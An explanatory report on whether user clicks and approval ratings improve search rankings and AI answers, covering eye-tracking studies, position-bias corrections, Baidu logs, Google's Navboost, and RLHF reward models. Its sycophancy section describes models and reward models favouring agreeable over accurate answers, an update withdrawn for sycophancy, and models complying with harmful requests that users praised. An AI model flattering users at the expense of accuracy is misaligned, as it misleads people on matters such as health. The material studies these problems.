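# Ranking by user engagement or by accuracy: can clicks improve AI-generated answers?

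## What clicks measure and where they enter an AI answer

Search engines, social feeds and AI assistants all adjust what they show according to how people use them. Search companies have long ranked results using click signals, which are records of what a user clicked, skipped or returned from. Makers of AI assistants now gather similar records, such as thumbs-up ratings and votes between two answers. This feedback is plentiful and cheap to collect, and it comes from the people who use the product. But users can like an answer without knowing whether it is true, so a company that learns from their feedback may make its answers more pleasant without making them more accurate.

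*Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, describes a test of health search that included the question "Can you use WD-40 for arthritis?", with "no" as the correct answer. Suppose that two assistants reply to this question. One says only that WD-40 is an oil-based lubricant that does not relieve arthritis. The other sympathizes with the user's pain, explains correctly that arthritis inflames the joints, and then falsely claims that rubbing a little WD-40 into a stiff knee brings many people relief. A reader with sore knees and no medical training might well prefer the second reply.

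In an experiment in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 80 participants filled in five surveys each, and in 273 of the 400 surveys (68.25%) they preferred a false answer to a true but uninformative one. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the participants may simply have wanted an answer with some substance. The significance test also treated the 400 choices as independent, although only 80 people made them.

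### Relevance, appeal, accuracy and engagement

Relevance is how well a page or answer fits what the user asked, whether or not it is true. Appeal is how much users like the page or answer when they see it. Accuracy is whether the claims in it are true, judged against evidence or expert consensus. Engagement is any measured use of a product, such as clicks, viewing time, reactions, replies and return visits.

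A forum post titled "WD-40 fixed my knees" would be highly relevant to someone searching for WD-40 and arthritis, even though its claim is false. If the writer was funny and the story ended well, readers would like it. It would also draw plenty of engagement, including replies warning that the advice is dangerous, which a count of replies would not distinguish from thanks. A hospital page that answers "no" in one line would get little engagement even from readers who were glad of it, because they would finish in ten seconds and have no reason to come back.

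Clarke and colleagues' scoring distinguishes relevance from accuracy. Assessors followed instructions from the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running series of search evaluations (TREC, 2022). They judged how useful each page was for answering the question and, separately, which answer it contained. The organisers then ranked incorrect pages below useless ones, with pages that were very useful but incorrect at the bottom. The forum post would rank near the top of a list ordered by relevance alone, but last in theirs. For an earlier edition of the track, NIST's *2019 Decision (Health Misinformation) Track* page lists three judgements per document: relevance, treatment effectiveness and credibility. A click log contains none of these separate judgements.

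Staff at social platforms also distinguish engagement from retention. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people, most of them from industry. It defines engagement narrowly, as an action on one item, and retention as the choice to use the platform at all, which companies measure with figures such as daily active users. Many participants had found that items with higher predicted engagement tended to have lower quality scores, though this did not hold everywhere.

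### Implicit and explicit feedback

Implicit feedback is information that a company infers from a user's behaviour, such as a click, rather than from a judgement the user gave. Its weakness is that one action can have several explanations. A user may click a result because it looks right, or because it appears first on the page, an effect researchers call position bias.

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a vote or a survey answer. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a study by academic researchers with partners at eBay, recommends that products offer a simple two-way rating, a menu of common problems and a text box, so that users can choose how much effort to spend. Effort matters because a small share of users often produces most of the engagement on a platform. Cunningham and colleagues see surveys as useful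 here because a platform can survey a random sample of its users, including people who rarely click or rate anything.

The two kinds of feedback are harder to separate in chat. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied what people type after an assistant replies. Users rephrase the request, point out a mistake, ask for something missing or, rarely, offer praise. The researchers call this implicit feedback because users give it in passing, even though "Great job!" is plainly a judgement. They labelled 109 conversations turn by turn and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages.

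Extracting this feedback by machine was hard. With the researchers' improved prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini correctly sorted messages in these conversations into positive, negative and no feedback only 55% of the time. Praise also didn't reliably indicate quality. In one of the two collections, the requests that drew praise were on average the worst written, and many came from users who were trying to persuade the model to do harmful tasks and encouraged it when it complied.

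### From the query to the citations

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NExT-Search*, describe how a typical AI search system works, and Google gives a similar account of its own features in a guide for website owners. For a user with a weedy lawn, the process runs roughly like this:

1. Query. The user asks "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". The system generates several narrower searches, such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Google calls this step query fan-out.
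2. Retrieval. For each search, the system fetches candidates from an index of the web, matching on meaning as well as on words. AI search systems typically fetch passages instead of whole pages.
3. Ranking. A ranking model puts the candidates in order. Its inputs can include matching terms, links from other sites, freshness and the past behaviour of users.
4. Grounding. The system gives the best passages to a language model as the material on which to base its answer. Engineers also call this retrieval-augmented generation.
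5. Writing. The language model combines the passages into one reply.
6. Citations. The system may attach links to the sources, so that the reader can check them.

Real systems do not always follow this sequence. According to *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a system may skip the search, may cut or ignore retrieved pages, and may mention a brand from the model's training even when the brand's own page is not among the cited sources. A link under an answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is based on that page. Grounding also passes on the faults of the sources, so a model that faithfully summarises the forum post will recommend WD-40.

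### Where user signals enter

User signals can affect such an answer at three points: when the system ranks the sources, when developers train the language model, and when the company chooses which version of the model to release.

Dai and colleagues describe ordinary web search as training its ranking model directly on which results users click and which they skip. More use brings more data, which improves the ranking and attracts more use. Google describes its generative features as rooted in its core ranking and quality systems, so whatever lifts a page in ordinary search can also lift it into an AI answer, even if no reader of that answer clicks on anything. Google presents grounding as a way to improve accuracy, among other things. But its core advice to site owners is to focus on what visitors would enjoy, find helpful and feel satisfied with, and enjoyment and satisfaction are closer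 to appeal than to accuracy.

The second point is training, where user signals usually pass through a reward model, which predicts how good people would find an answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) calls this a preference model and describes the usual method. Crowdworkers see several answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers train the reward model on these choices until it can score answers that no person has rated. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. This method is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A simpler use of the same scores is best-of-n sampling, in which the system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Ratings from users of a finished product can also feed this process, as they did in training the ChatGPT update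 that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

A reward model only estimates approval, and the estimate has errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the choices of people and reward models on altered answers. The reward models favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did, but favoured agreeable answers about as much. Fitting reward models more closely to human choices should therefore reduce their bias towards jargon, but it would preserve any preference people already have for agreeable answers. Language models used as judges favoured sycophantic answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

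The third point is when the company compares finished versions of a product in an A/B test, which gives two versions to randomly chosen users and measures what they do. Cunningham and colleagues report that experiments before a launch typically run for one or two weeks and track changes in clicks, views and quality scores. Some teams also keep a group of users on the old version for six to twelve months. The short tests will miss slow harms. Someone who rubs WD-40 on a knee may need more than two weeks to realize that it does not work, and by then the company has counted the cheerful answer as a success.

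Public votes can serve the same purpose. On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models, a user asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and ranks them. If a company repeatedly releases whichever version of its model wins, it selects for whatever wins votes, even if it never trains on them.

Feedback on a finished answer is also hard to trace to its cause. Dai and colleagues point out that a dislike does not show whether the fault lay in the sub-queries, the retrieved passages or the writing. A user who asked the WD-40 question might also dislike a correct answer because it was "no".

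### Why a proxy for accuracy can select the wrong answer

A proxy is a quantity that someone measures and optimises in place of the one they want. Approval looks like a reasonable proxy for accuracy, since people generally prefer true answers to false ones. An invented formula shows how it can still fail. Let each answer have a score from 0 to 10 for accuracy and another for agreeableness, and let

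approval = 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × agreeableness.

Answer A has accuracy 9 and agreeableness 3, so its approval is 5.4 + 1.2 = 6.6. Answer B has accuracy 6 and agreeableness 10, so its approval is 3.6 + 4.0 = 7.6. A system that selects by approval shows B, the less accurate answer, even though accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and agreeableness only 0.4. In general, the less accurate answer gets higher approval whenever its lead in agreeableness is more than 1.5 times its deficit in accuracy. Here the deficit is 3, so any lead above 4.5 is enough, and B's lead is 7.

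Approval picks the more accurate answer when the candidates differ only in accuracy. For example, if B were only as agreeable as A, its approval would fall to 4.8 and A would win. Between these cases, approval is right most of the time. If accuracy and agreeableness were independent and spread evenly over the range, approval would have a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy, but would still pick the less accurate of two random answers about 19% of the time. A larger pool of candidates need not make this worse, because it may contain an answer that scores well on both. The problem is questions where more accurate answers tend to be less agreeable, most obviously those where the user is mistaken.

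Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworker choices collected by the AI company Anthropic, and tested 23 features of the answers. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6%. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied the same dataset and two others, using a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives their main measure, the share of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred minus the share in which the less agreeable answer was.

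| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it appears where the user is right, so agreeing doesn't reduce accuracy. The bottom row is worrying, at least for Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favored answers that endorsed a bad claim. In Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries to study diverse values, people leaned slightly against such answers. No fixed weight like 0.4 describes people in general, because the preference depends on whom a company asks and about what.

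The weight of 0.6 on accuracy may also be too high, because users can reward only the accuracy they perceive. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers had models write more or less assertively and asked crowdworkers to mark errors. The crowdworkers trusted the assertive answers more and were less likely to notice factual errors in them.

Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation, is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022). Its mildest form, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart, requires only an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. When an answer has the highest approval, part of its score tends to come from something other than accuracy, so the score overstates its accuracy.

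The problem is worse when optimisation changes the behaviour that produced the correlation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars move among human drivers. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a sensible proxy. When the researchers trained the self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than under ordinary driving. They found the same pattern in RLHF. Approval may track accuracy well in the answers a model writes today, but less well after the model is trained for approval.

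How strongly a developer can safely optimize for a measure such as user approval depends on how the measure errs. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. For approval, the discrepancy is very large when users strongly approve of a badly wrong answer. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, stricter selection weakens the link between measure and goal only slowly. If very large discrepancies are more common than that, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal among the top candidates. Selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can then be counterproductive, even when the overall correlation is 0.99.

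Developers who use RLHF already limit how hard they optimize for the proxy by adding a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from the original model's. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this general kind of penalty can guarantee some improvement in the true goal, and that the penalty needs to be stronger when the proxy is less correlated with the goal.

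## Do clicks show which result is relevant? Eye tracking and search logs

A search engine that ranks pages partly by past clicks relies on users to recognise the relevant ones. Researchers have checked how well users do this by tracking their eyes as they search. They have also trained ranking models on millions of logged searches and compared the rankings with expert judgements. Clicks carry information about relevance, but users can click only what they have seen, and they tend to favour the result the search engine puts first.

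### What people look at before they click

For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues asked Cornell University students to answer ten questions using Google while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Five questions required finding a particular page, such as the route map for Greyhound buses, and the other five required finding a fact, such as the name of the researcher who discovered the first modern antibiotic. The students chose their own search terms and could follow any link.

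The first phase had 34 students, 29 of them with usable eye recordings. The second phase had 22 students, 16 with usable recordings, and added software between the browser and Google that could change the order of the results. One group saw Google's normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and the third saw the whole page of about ten results in reverse. The researchers assigned students to these groups at random, according to *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, a longer journal version by Joachims, Granka and colleagues. None of the students suspected any manipulation.

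The researchers also needed a measure of relevance that did not depend on clicks. They asked five judges to order the previews from each results page (the title, excerpt and address Google shows for a link) by how likely each seemed to lead to relevant information. In the first phase, the judges saw each page's previews in random order so that Google's ranking could not influence them.

Students generally read from top to bottom. They looked at the first two previews about equally often, but their first click was on the first link far more often than on the second. They looked less at results further down, especially after the fifth or sixth, where most students had to scroll. Before clicking the third link, students had looked at the second preview in 83% of cases and at the first in 74%. They looked at the preview just below the link they clicked only about half the time. A missing click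 is therefore weak evidence about the relevance of a page low on the list, because the user may never have noticed it.

The students still responded to relevance as well as position, since reversing the order of the results changed what they did. With the order reversed, they looked at more previews and clicked further down, at an average rank of 4.03 instead of 2.66. They also clicked less often, with 0.64 clicks per query instead of 0.80.

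### Trust bias and quality bias

Position affected which of the first two links students clicked, even when they saw both. The table gives the number of cases in the second phase, grouped by which preview the judges considered more relevant. "First" means the link at the top of the page as the student saw it.

| Order shown | More relevant preview | Clicked neither | Clicked only first | Clicked only second | Clicked both |
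|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 15 | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 11 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Normal | Equal | 19 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Swapped | First | 11 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 17 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Swapped | Equal | 36 | 11 | 3 | 0 |

In Google's normal order, students who clicked only one of the two links chose the more relevant one 19 times out of 20 when it was first, but 2 times out of 7 when it was second. The pattern was similar when the results were swapped: students chose the more relevant link 15 times out of 16 when it was first and 7 times out of 17 when it was second. Where the judges saw no difference between the previews, students chose the first link in 20 of 24 cases across both orders.

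Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, meaning that users click a highly ranked link partly because they trust the search engine to put the best result there. This differs from failing to see the lower link. The counts are small and come from about a dozen students, so the exact percentages mean little, but the preference for the first link appears in both orders.

Clicks also depended on the quality of the whole list. The researchers gave each preview a relevance rank, with 1 for the judges' favourite. Among clicks on the top five positions, the average relevance rank was 2.67 in the normal and swapped orders and 3.27 in the reversed order. Students clicked less relevant links when the list was worse, which the researchers call quality bias. A click shows that a link looked good compared with the others the user saw, so the same page can get more clicks on a poor list than on a good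 one.

### Reading clicks as comparisons

To reduce both biases, the researchers treated clicks as comparisons between links. Suppose a user sees seven links and clicks the first, third and fifth:

**1** · 2 · **3** · 4 · **5** · 6 · 7

Since people usually read downwards, the user probably saw link 2 and skipped it before clicking link 3. The "click > skip above" rule treats link 3 as more relevant than link 2, and link 5 as more relevant than links 2 and 4. It draws no conclusion about link 1, because there was no link above it to skip, or about links 6 and 7, because the user may not have seen them.

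In the first phase, these inferences agreed with the judges in 80.8% of cases. Random guessing would give 50%, and two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. In the second phase, the inferences agreed with the judges in 83.1% of cases, about as often as the judges agreed with each other (82.5%). Swapping or reversing the results did not significantly change the accuracy of the inferences.

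When the judges rated the pages instead of the previews, clicks agreed with their ratings 78.2% of the time, compared with 86.4% agreement between judges. A small drop from the preview results makes sense, because users choose a link before reading the page.

Another rule did slightly better in the first phase. Under this rule, a clicked link counts as more relevant than the link just below it if the user didn't click that one. Its inferences matched the judges' assessments 84.1% of the time. But this rule mostly confirms Google's existing order. If users had blindly clicked the first link every time, 62.4% of the inferences would still have been correct. In the second phase, the rule's agreement with the judges fell to 70.4%.

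The judges rated how relevant each page was, and nobody asked them to check its facts. They could have ranked a page first even if it named the wrong discoverer of the first modern antibiotic, and a student who clicked it would have counted as agreeing with them. The 80.8% agreement is therefore evidence that clicks indicate relevance, but it doesn't show whether they indicate accuracy.

### The examination model

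"Click > skip above" has a drawback as training data. It compares a clicked link only with links above it, so every preference it produces contradicts the current ranking. A model trained on such preferences tends to reverse the list unless developers add further rules, as Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*. They start instead from the examination model, which splits the probability of a click into two parts:

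P(click) = P(seen) × P(attractive if seen)

In its simplest form, P(seen) depends only on a result's position, and P(attractive if seen) depends on how relevant the result looks to the user.

For example, suppose 1,000 people search for the same thing. Page A is at rank 1, where everyone sees it, and gets 300 clicks. Page B is at rank 5, where only 20% of people see it, and gets 100 clicks. A has three times as many clicks, but its attractiveness is 300 ÷ 1,000 = 0.30. Only 200 people saw B, so its attractiveness is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.50. When we correct for position, B should rank above A.

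Inverse propensity weighting applies this correction to individual clicks. Each click counts as 1 divided by the propensity, which is the probability that the user saw the result. A click on A counts once and a click on B counts five times, so A totals 300 and B totals 500. If n people search, a share p of them see the page, and a share a of those find it attractive, the log will contain about n × p × a clicks. Dividing by p leaves n × a, the number of clicks to expect if everyone had seen the page.

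A ranking model can learn from these weighted clicks directly. Joachims and colleagues give each possible ranking a loss, where lower is better:

loss = sum over all clicks of (new rank ÷ P(seen at old rank))

In the example, putting A first gives a loss of 300 × 1 + 500 × 2 = 1,300. Putting B first gives 500 × 1 + 300 × 2 = 1,100, so the model ranks B first. Without the weights, the losses would be 500 with A first and 700 with B first, so A would stay first. Because each click has its own weight, the method can also learn from queries that appear only once.

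### What the weighting assumes

The method requires that users have some chance of seeing every relevant page. A page that nobody sees gets no clicks, so weighting the clicks can't show that it is relevant.

Developers also have to know how quickly attention falls with rank, and ordinary click logs may not reveal it. Suppose that A always appears at rank 1 and B always at rank 5. If B's click rate is 10%, it could be that 20% of people see rank 5 and half of them like B. It could equally be that half of people see rank 5 and only 20% of them like B, in which case A is the better page. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, prove that a widely used type of ranking model can separate the effects of position and relevance only if the same pages, or pages with similar features, appear at different ranks. They also show that a strong existing ranking does no harm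 by itself if the model describes user behaviour correctly, but can magnify errors if it doesn't.

One solution is to swap results for a small share of users. If 30% of users click a page at rank 1 and 6% click it after a swap to rank 5, developers can estimate that users are one fifth as likely to see a result at rank 5 as at rank 1. Swaps make the results slightly worse for the people who see them, but once developers have estimated attention, they can train on ordinary logs.

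The method also assumes that users who see a page are more likely to click it if it is relevant. They may still skip a relevant page or click an irrelevant one by mistake, but Joachims and colleagues prove that, with enough data, such errors do not change which ranking is best if this assumption holds. The proof uses one click rate for all relevant pages and another for all irrelevant pages, so it doesn't cover a page whose misleading preview draws more clicks than a relevant page would.

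Trust bias complicates the model further because it changes how users respond to a result they have seen. In the eye-tracking study, students saw the first two previews about equally often, so correcting only for where people looked would not have removed the extra clicks on the first link. A swap experiment measures the whole drop in clicks, so it captures some of the effect of trust, but its estimate is then no longer strictly the probability of being seen. The 2016 model can include trust by letting the click rate for a seen result vary with its position.

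Joachims and colleagues first tested the weighting on simulated clicks. With enough data, the weighted method came close to a model trained on expert labels, while a model trained on unweighted clicks hardly improved as the data grew. With little data, the unweighted model did better because a few heavily weighted clicks could distort the weighted method's results. Capping the largest weights helped. The results were encouraging, but the test was easier than real use because the researchers had generated the clicks using the examination model itself.

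They then tested the method on a working search engine for scientific articles. They swapped results for a week to estimate attention, then trained the model on 21 days of clicks. To compare two rankings, they used interleaving, which mixes results from both into one list and credits whichever ranking attracts more clicks. Against the engine's hand-tuned ranking, the weighted model won on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. It also beat the unweighted model by 95 queries to 60, with 102 ties. The correction therefore helped on a real product, as measured by users' clicks.

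### The test on Baidu's search logs

The Chinese search company Baidu made a larger test possible by releasing logs of more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022. It also released about 7,000 queries for which experts had graded the relevance of results from 0 to 4. Researchers could therefore train a model on clicks and check its rankings against the experts' grades. The dataset's creators found that common corrections for position did little to improve rankings. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues repeated the work with cleaner data and more careful tuning in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024).

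They trained models on about 1.8 million sessions and compared six methods that correct for position with three that do not. The table shows some of the results. The click error measures how badly a model predicts clicks, so lower is better. The ranking score adds up the expert grades of the top ten results, giving more weight to those near the top, so higher is better. The click-trained models in the table all used the same language-model representation of queries and pages.

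| Method | Click error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.944 | 6.69 |
| Clicks without correction | 0.221 | 7.55 |
| Clicks with position and relevance learned together | 0.213 | 7.64 |
| Clicks with inverse propensity weighting | 0.214 | 7.44 |
| LambdaRank on clicks, without correction | – | 8.23 |
| BM25, a word-matching formula | – | 9.54 |

Correcting for position improved click predictions but did not reliably improve rankings. The model that learned position and relevance together scored slightly higher than the uncorrected one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Inverse propensity weighting made the ranking significantly worse. Some methods that consider the whole list gained a little from correction. Switching to LambdaRank, a training method that compares results with one another, had a much larger effect than any correction.

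BM25, a formula from the 1990s that doesn't use clicks, scored higher than every click-trained model in this comparison. It rates a page by how often it contains the words of the query, with adjustments for rare words and page length. Some of the click-trained models had the BM25 score as an input, but training on clicks made their rankings worse than those of BM25 alone.

Hager and colleagues also trained larger language models from scratch on the clicks. The best of these models scored 8.48 and used no correction for position. Adding inverse propensity weighting lowered its score to 7.45. A different correction raised a weaker model's score from 7.25 to 7.46.

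Four ways of estimating position bias all showed attention falling steeply down the page, so a lack of bias doesn't explain the failure. But the experts may have valued different pages from the users, who had their own reasons for searching and might have been partway through a longer task. The test also differed from the training data. The clicks came from the top ten results, while the graded pages came from as far down as the top 1,000, and only 12.7% of the graded queries appeared in the training set. A model that has learned to choose among ten good pages may do badly at rejecting poor ones.

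These results come from one search engine, and the researchers corrected only for position. Other information in the logs, such as each result's height on the screen, may help. *RewardRank* (2025) reports a method that predicts whether a whole list of results will attract any click. The method scored 8.42 on Baidu's graded queries, above LambdaRank's 8.23 but well below BM25's 9.54.

### Clicks compared with labels from a language model

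Language models are another cheap source of training data, and they can grade a page's relevance before anyone clicks it. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared the two sources in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, using logs from Baidu and from Sogou, another Chinese search engine. For each search engine, they trained models on about 260,000 queries and tested them against human grades. They gave the language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, up to ten results for a query, and it graded them from 0 to 4 using the same guidelines as the human graders.

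The table shows ranking scores for the top ten results, on a scale where 1 is a perfect order. The click-trained models used the correction that had performed best overall in the Sogou experiments.

| Query frequency | Sogou, clicks | Sogou, model labels | Baidu, clicks | Baidu, model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.947 | 0.945 | 0.627 | 0.620 |
| Middle | 0.859 | 0.889 | 0.638 | 0.654 |
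| Low | 0.847 | 0.853 | 0.571 | 0.621 |
| All | 0.868 | 0.882 | 0.606 | 0.631 |

Clicks gave better rankings for frequent queries, and model labels gave better rankings for the rest. On frequent queries, the advantage of clicks was small over the top ten results but larger for the first result on Sogou, where clicks scored 0.923 and model labels 0.833. On Baidu, the clearest difference was for rare queries, where model labels led by 0.05. The comparison may favour the language model somewhat, because it followed the same guidelines used to produce the test grades, whereas users clicked for their own purposes.

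Yu and colleagues suggest that the two sources capture different things. A popular query often has many pages on the right topic, and clicks can help identify the more authoritative or better-made ones. Rare queries attract few clicks, so a model that can process the text of the query and the page has an advantage. The researchers tested this explanation indirectly by adding other page features to each model, and the results were broadly consistent with it.

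They also tested whether the models could recognise bad results. When they added ten pages that people had checked and found irrelevant, the click-trained model lost much more accuracy than the one trained on model labels. Giving the click-trained model irrelevant examples during training improved it. Ten pages are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits the idea that click-trained models struggled on Baidu's graded pages because they had seen few poor pages in training.

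The language model gave the lowest grade much less often than people did, which suggests that it accepted too many irrelevant pages. Training on both clicks and the model's labels worked best overall, with a score of 0.890 on Sogou and 0.633 on Baidu. Correcting clicks for position alone again made almost no difference, with a score of 0.866 on Sogou compared with 0.867 for uncorrected clicks.

### What correction for position can repair

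Correction can help a good page that is ranked too low, provided that some users see it and the developer can estimate how many others do not. Popular queries are easiest because they produce many clicks. But the correction becomes harder to check as the ranking improves. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) models a user who knows that the ranking is informative and decides whether looking further is worth the effort. Such a user has good reason to trust the first result of a good search engine. When the ranking is better, people look further down less often, so the engine collects less evidence about pages it has ranked too low.

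Even when a user inspects only one result, this model allows several explanations. The user may have found a good page, given up on a bad list, or planned from the start to look only at the top result. Knowing which result the user saw is not enough to distinguish these explanations, but a later action, such as a purchase, can help. Ma also reports that a model trained on how far users looked down the page agreed with Baidu's experts better than comparable click-trained models did, so the logs may contain useful information that standard corrections miss.

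None of these corrections makes a false page less attractive. Suppose page A in the earlier example is the hospital page that correctly says WD-40 does not treat arthritis, and page B is the forum post claiming that it does. Everyone sees A and 30% click it, while only a fifth of users see B but half of those click it. Because inverse propensity weighting correctly adjusts for how many users see each page, it would move the forum post to the top.

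## Google: click data in search ranking and in Gemini's sources

Search companies keep most of their ranking methods secret, but a lawsuit forced Google to explain part of how it uses clicks. The US government and a group of states sued the company in 2020 for illegally protecting its monopoly in search. The first trial took place in September 2023, the ruling against Google came in August 2024, and a second trial, about remedies, followed in May 2025 (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025). The plaintiffs argued that Google's deals to be the default search engine on phones and browsers brought it more users than any rival, and therefore more data. Google's engineers had to describe how the company uses this data, and experts for the two sides disagreed about how much it improves search results.

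### Navboost, Glue and RankEmbed

Navboost is a table that counts, for each query, how often users clicked each page over the most recent 13 months, with separate counts by location and device type. Someone who types "football" on a phone in Manchester can therefore get different results from someone on a laptop in Dallas. This description comes from *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), call notes published by the U.S. Department of Justice. Nayak is a Google vice president for search, and Google's lawyers and its expert witness James Allan were also on the call, so the notes give the company's own account.

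According to the same notes, an earlier Google signal compared how often users clicked a link with how often they saw it. Position bias, the tendency of users to click links placed higher on the page, distorted this signal, so using it would have reinforced the existing ranking. An engineer therefore developed a version that accounted for position.

Navboost is part of a larger log named Glue. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), in which Judge Amit Mehta decided on remedies, describes Glue as a "super query log". For each search, it records:

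- the text and language of the query, with the user's location and device
- the links and other features on the results page, such as maps and images
- what the user did there, including clicks, hovers and time on the page
- how Google interpreted the query, including any spelling correction

Google also runs a faster version, Instant Glue, which uses only the last 24 hours of logs and has a delay of about ten minutes. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023), a set of slides he prepared as an expert witness against Google, includes an internal example. On the day of the terrorist attack in Nice, France, people who searched for "nice pictures" mostly wanted news and photographs from the city. Instant Glue could use their behaviour to detect this change and remove the usual block of attractive images.

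A table of past clicks has little to offer when a query is new. RankEmbed, a machine-learning model, can handle such queries because it compares meanings. It converts the query into a list of numbers and does the same for each page, then multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. In a toy version with two numbers, the first could stand for arthritis and the second for WD-40:

- query about WD-40 and arthritis: (0.7, 0.7)
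- page about WD-40 and arthritis: (0.6, 0.8), which scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.98
- page about diets for arthritis: (0.9, 0.1), which scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.70

The page that covers both subjects scores highest, even if nobody has ever clicked it. In this toy version of the model, a page claiming that WD-40 cures arthritis would score as well as one denying it. The real model uses far more numbers and learns them from data.

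According to the District Court, Google trained RankEmbed on part of 70 days of search logs and on human raters' scores for search results. The notes of Nayak's call instead mention a sample from a single month. RankEmbed gives better results than Google's earlier ranking models and uses a hundredth as much data.

The sources also differ on rare queries. Nayak testified at the first trial that RankEmbedBERT, a later version of RankEmbed, was particularly helpful for them, but according to the notes of his call, RankEmbed can do poorly on them. Both statements could be true if the earlier methods did even worse.

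### Relevance and trust as separate signals

Google's engineers combine clicks with other evidence of relevance. Hyung-Jin Kim, who spent years developing Navboost, named links from other pages, the words on the page, and clicks as three basic signals in a conversation that the U.S. Department of Justice published as *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). Historically, the click signal was the time a user spent on a page before returning to the results. A long visit can mean that the page answered the question, or only that it was entertaining.

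Google gives pages a separate quality score for trustworthiness. Kim said he had started the page-quality team 17 years earlier, when "content farms" were paying students 50 cents an article to write thousands of articles on each topic. Google needed a way to find authoritative sources among pages that all matched the query. One input to the quality score is a page's distance, through links, from a source that Google already knows to be good.

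The quality score depends mainly on the site and only occasionally on the query, so it could rank a hospital's website above a forum. It would be less useful against a false claim on a reputable site.

Nayak said Google avoids simply predicting clicks because people can easily manipulate them and because they are a poor proxy for a better user experience. According to notes of his call, Google's top result for "did the Holocaust occur" was reportedly a page by a Holocaust denier. The page was on topic, and Google changed its ranking so that reliable results would come first. It is unclear from the notes whether clicks had helped the page reach the top.

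### What the human raters test

Google also has people score its search results and combines their scores into a measure of "information satisfaction", or IS. The version in dispute at the trial, IS4@5, covers the top five positions and includes features such as maps as well as ordinary links. The first position has a weight of 1, the second 0.50, the third 0.33, the fourth 0.25 and the fifth 0.20. To give a sense of scale, Nayak testified that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the IS score by about half a point.

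Oard's slides show that Google uses both clicks and raters' scores to produce its rankings and to test them. It tunes Navboost's parameters to get the highest IS scores. It fine-tunes two other ranking models, RankBrain and DeepRank, on raters' scores, and trains RankEmbedBERT on both those scores and click logs. Google also measures how users behave in live experiments before it decides whether to launch a change.

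This arrangement gives the raters some control over how much clicks affect the ranking. If many users clicked on a page that raters thought was poor, training on the raters' scores could reduce the influence of those clicks. But Goodhart's law applies to raters' scores too, so a high score is weaker evidence of quality once Google has tuned its ranking to increase those scores.

The raters are also an imperfect check on accuracy. One internal document that Oard quoted describes the score as "an approximation of user utility", or usefulness. Like users, raters can mark down only the errors they notice. According to other Google documents, raters may not understand technical queries, cannot accurately judge popularity, and sometimes pay too little attention to whether a result is up to date.

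### How much does user data improve search?

Google's lawyers asked Professor Edward Fox to test how much search quality depends on the amount of user data used for training. Starting from a frozen copy of its search engine, Google retrained six ranking components on less user data, and Fox compared the IS scores of the two versions. According to Oard's slides, Fox then compared the difference with the gap between Google and Microsoft's Bing.

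| Comparison | Difference in IS4@5 |
|---|---|
| Google and Bing | 3.924 ± 0.328 |
| Frozen Google and Google retrained on less user data | 0.113 ± 0.117 |

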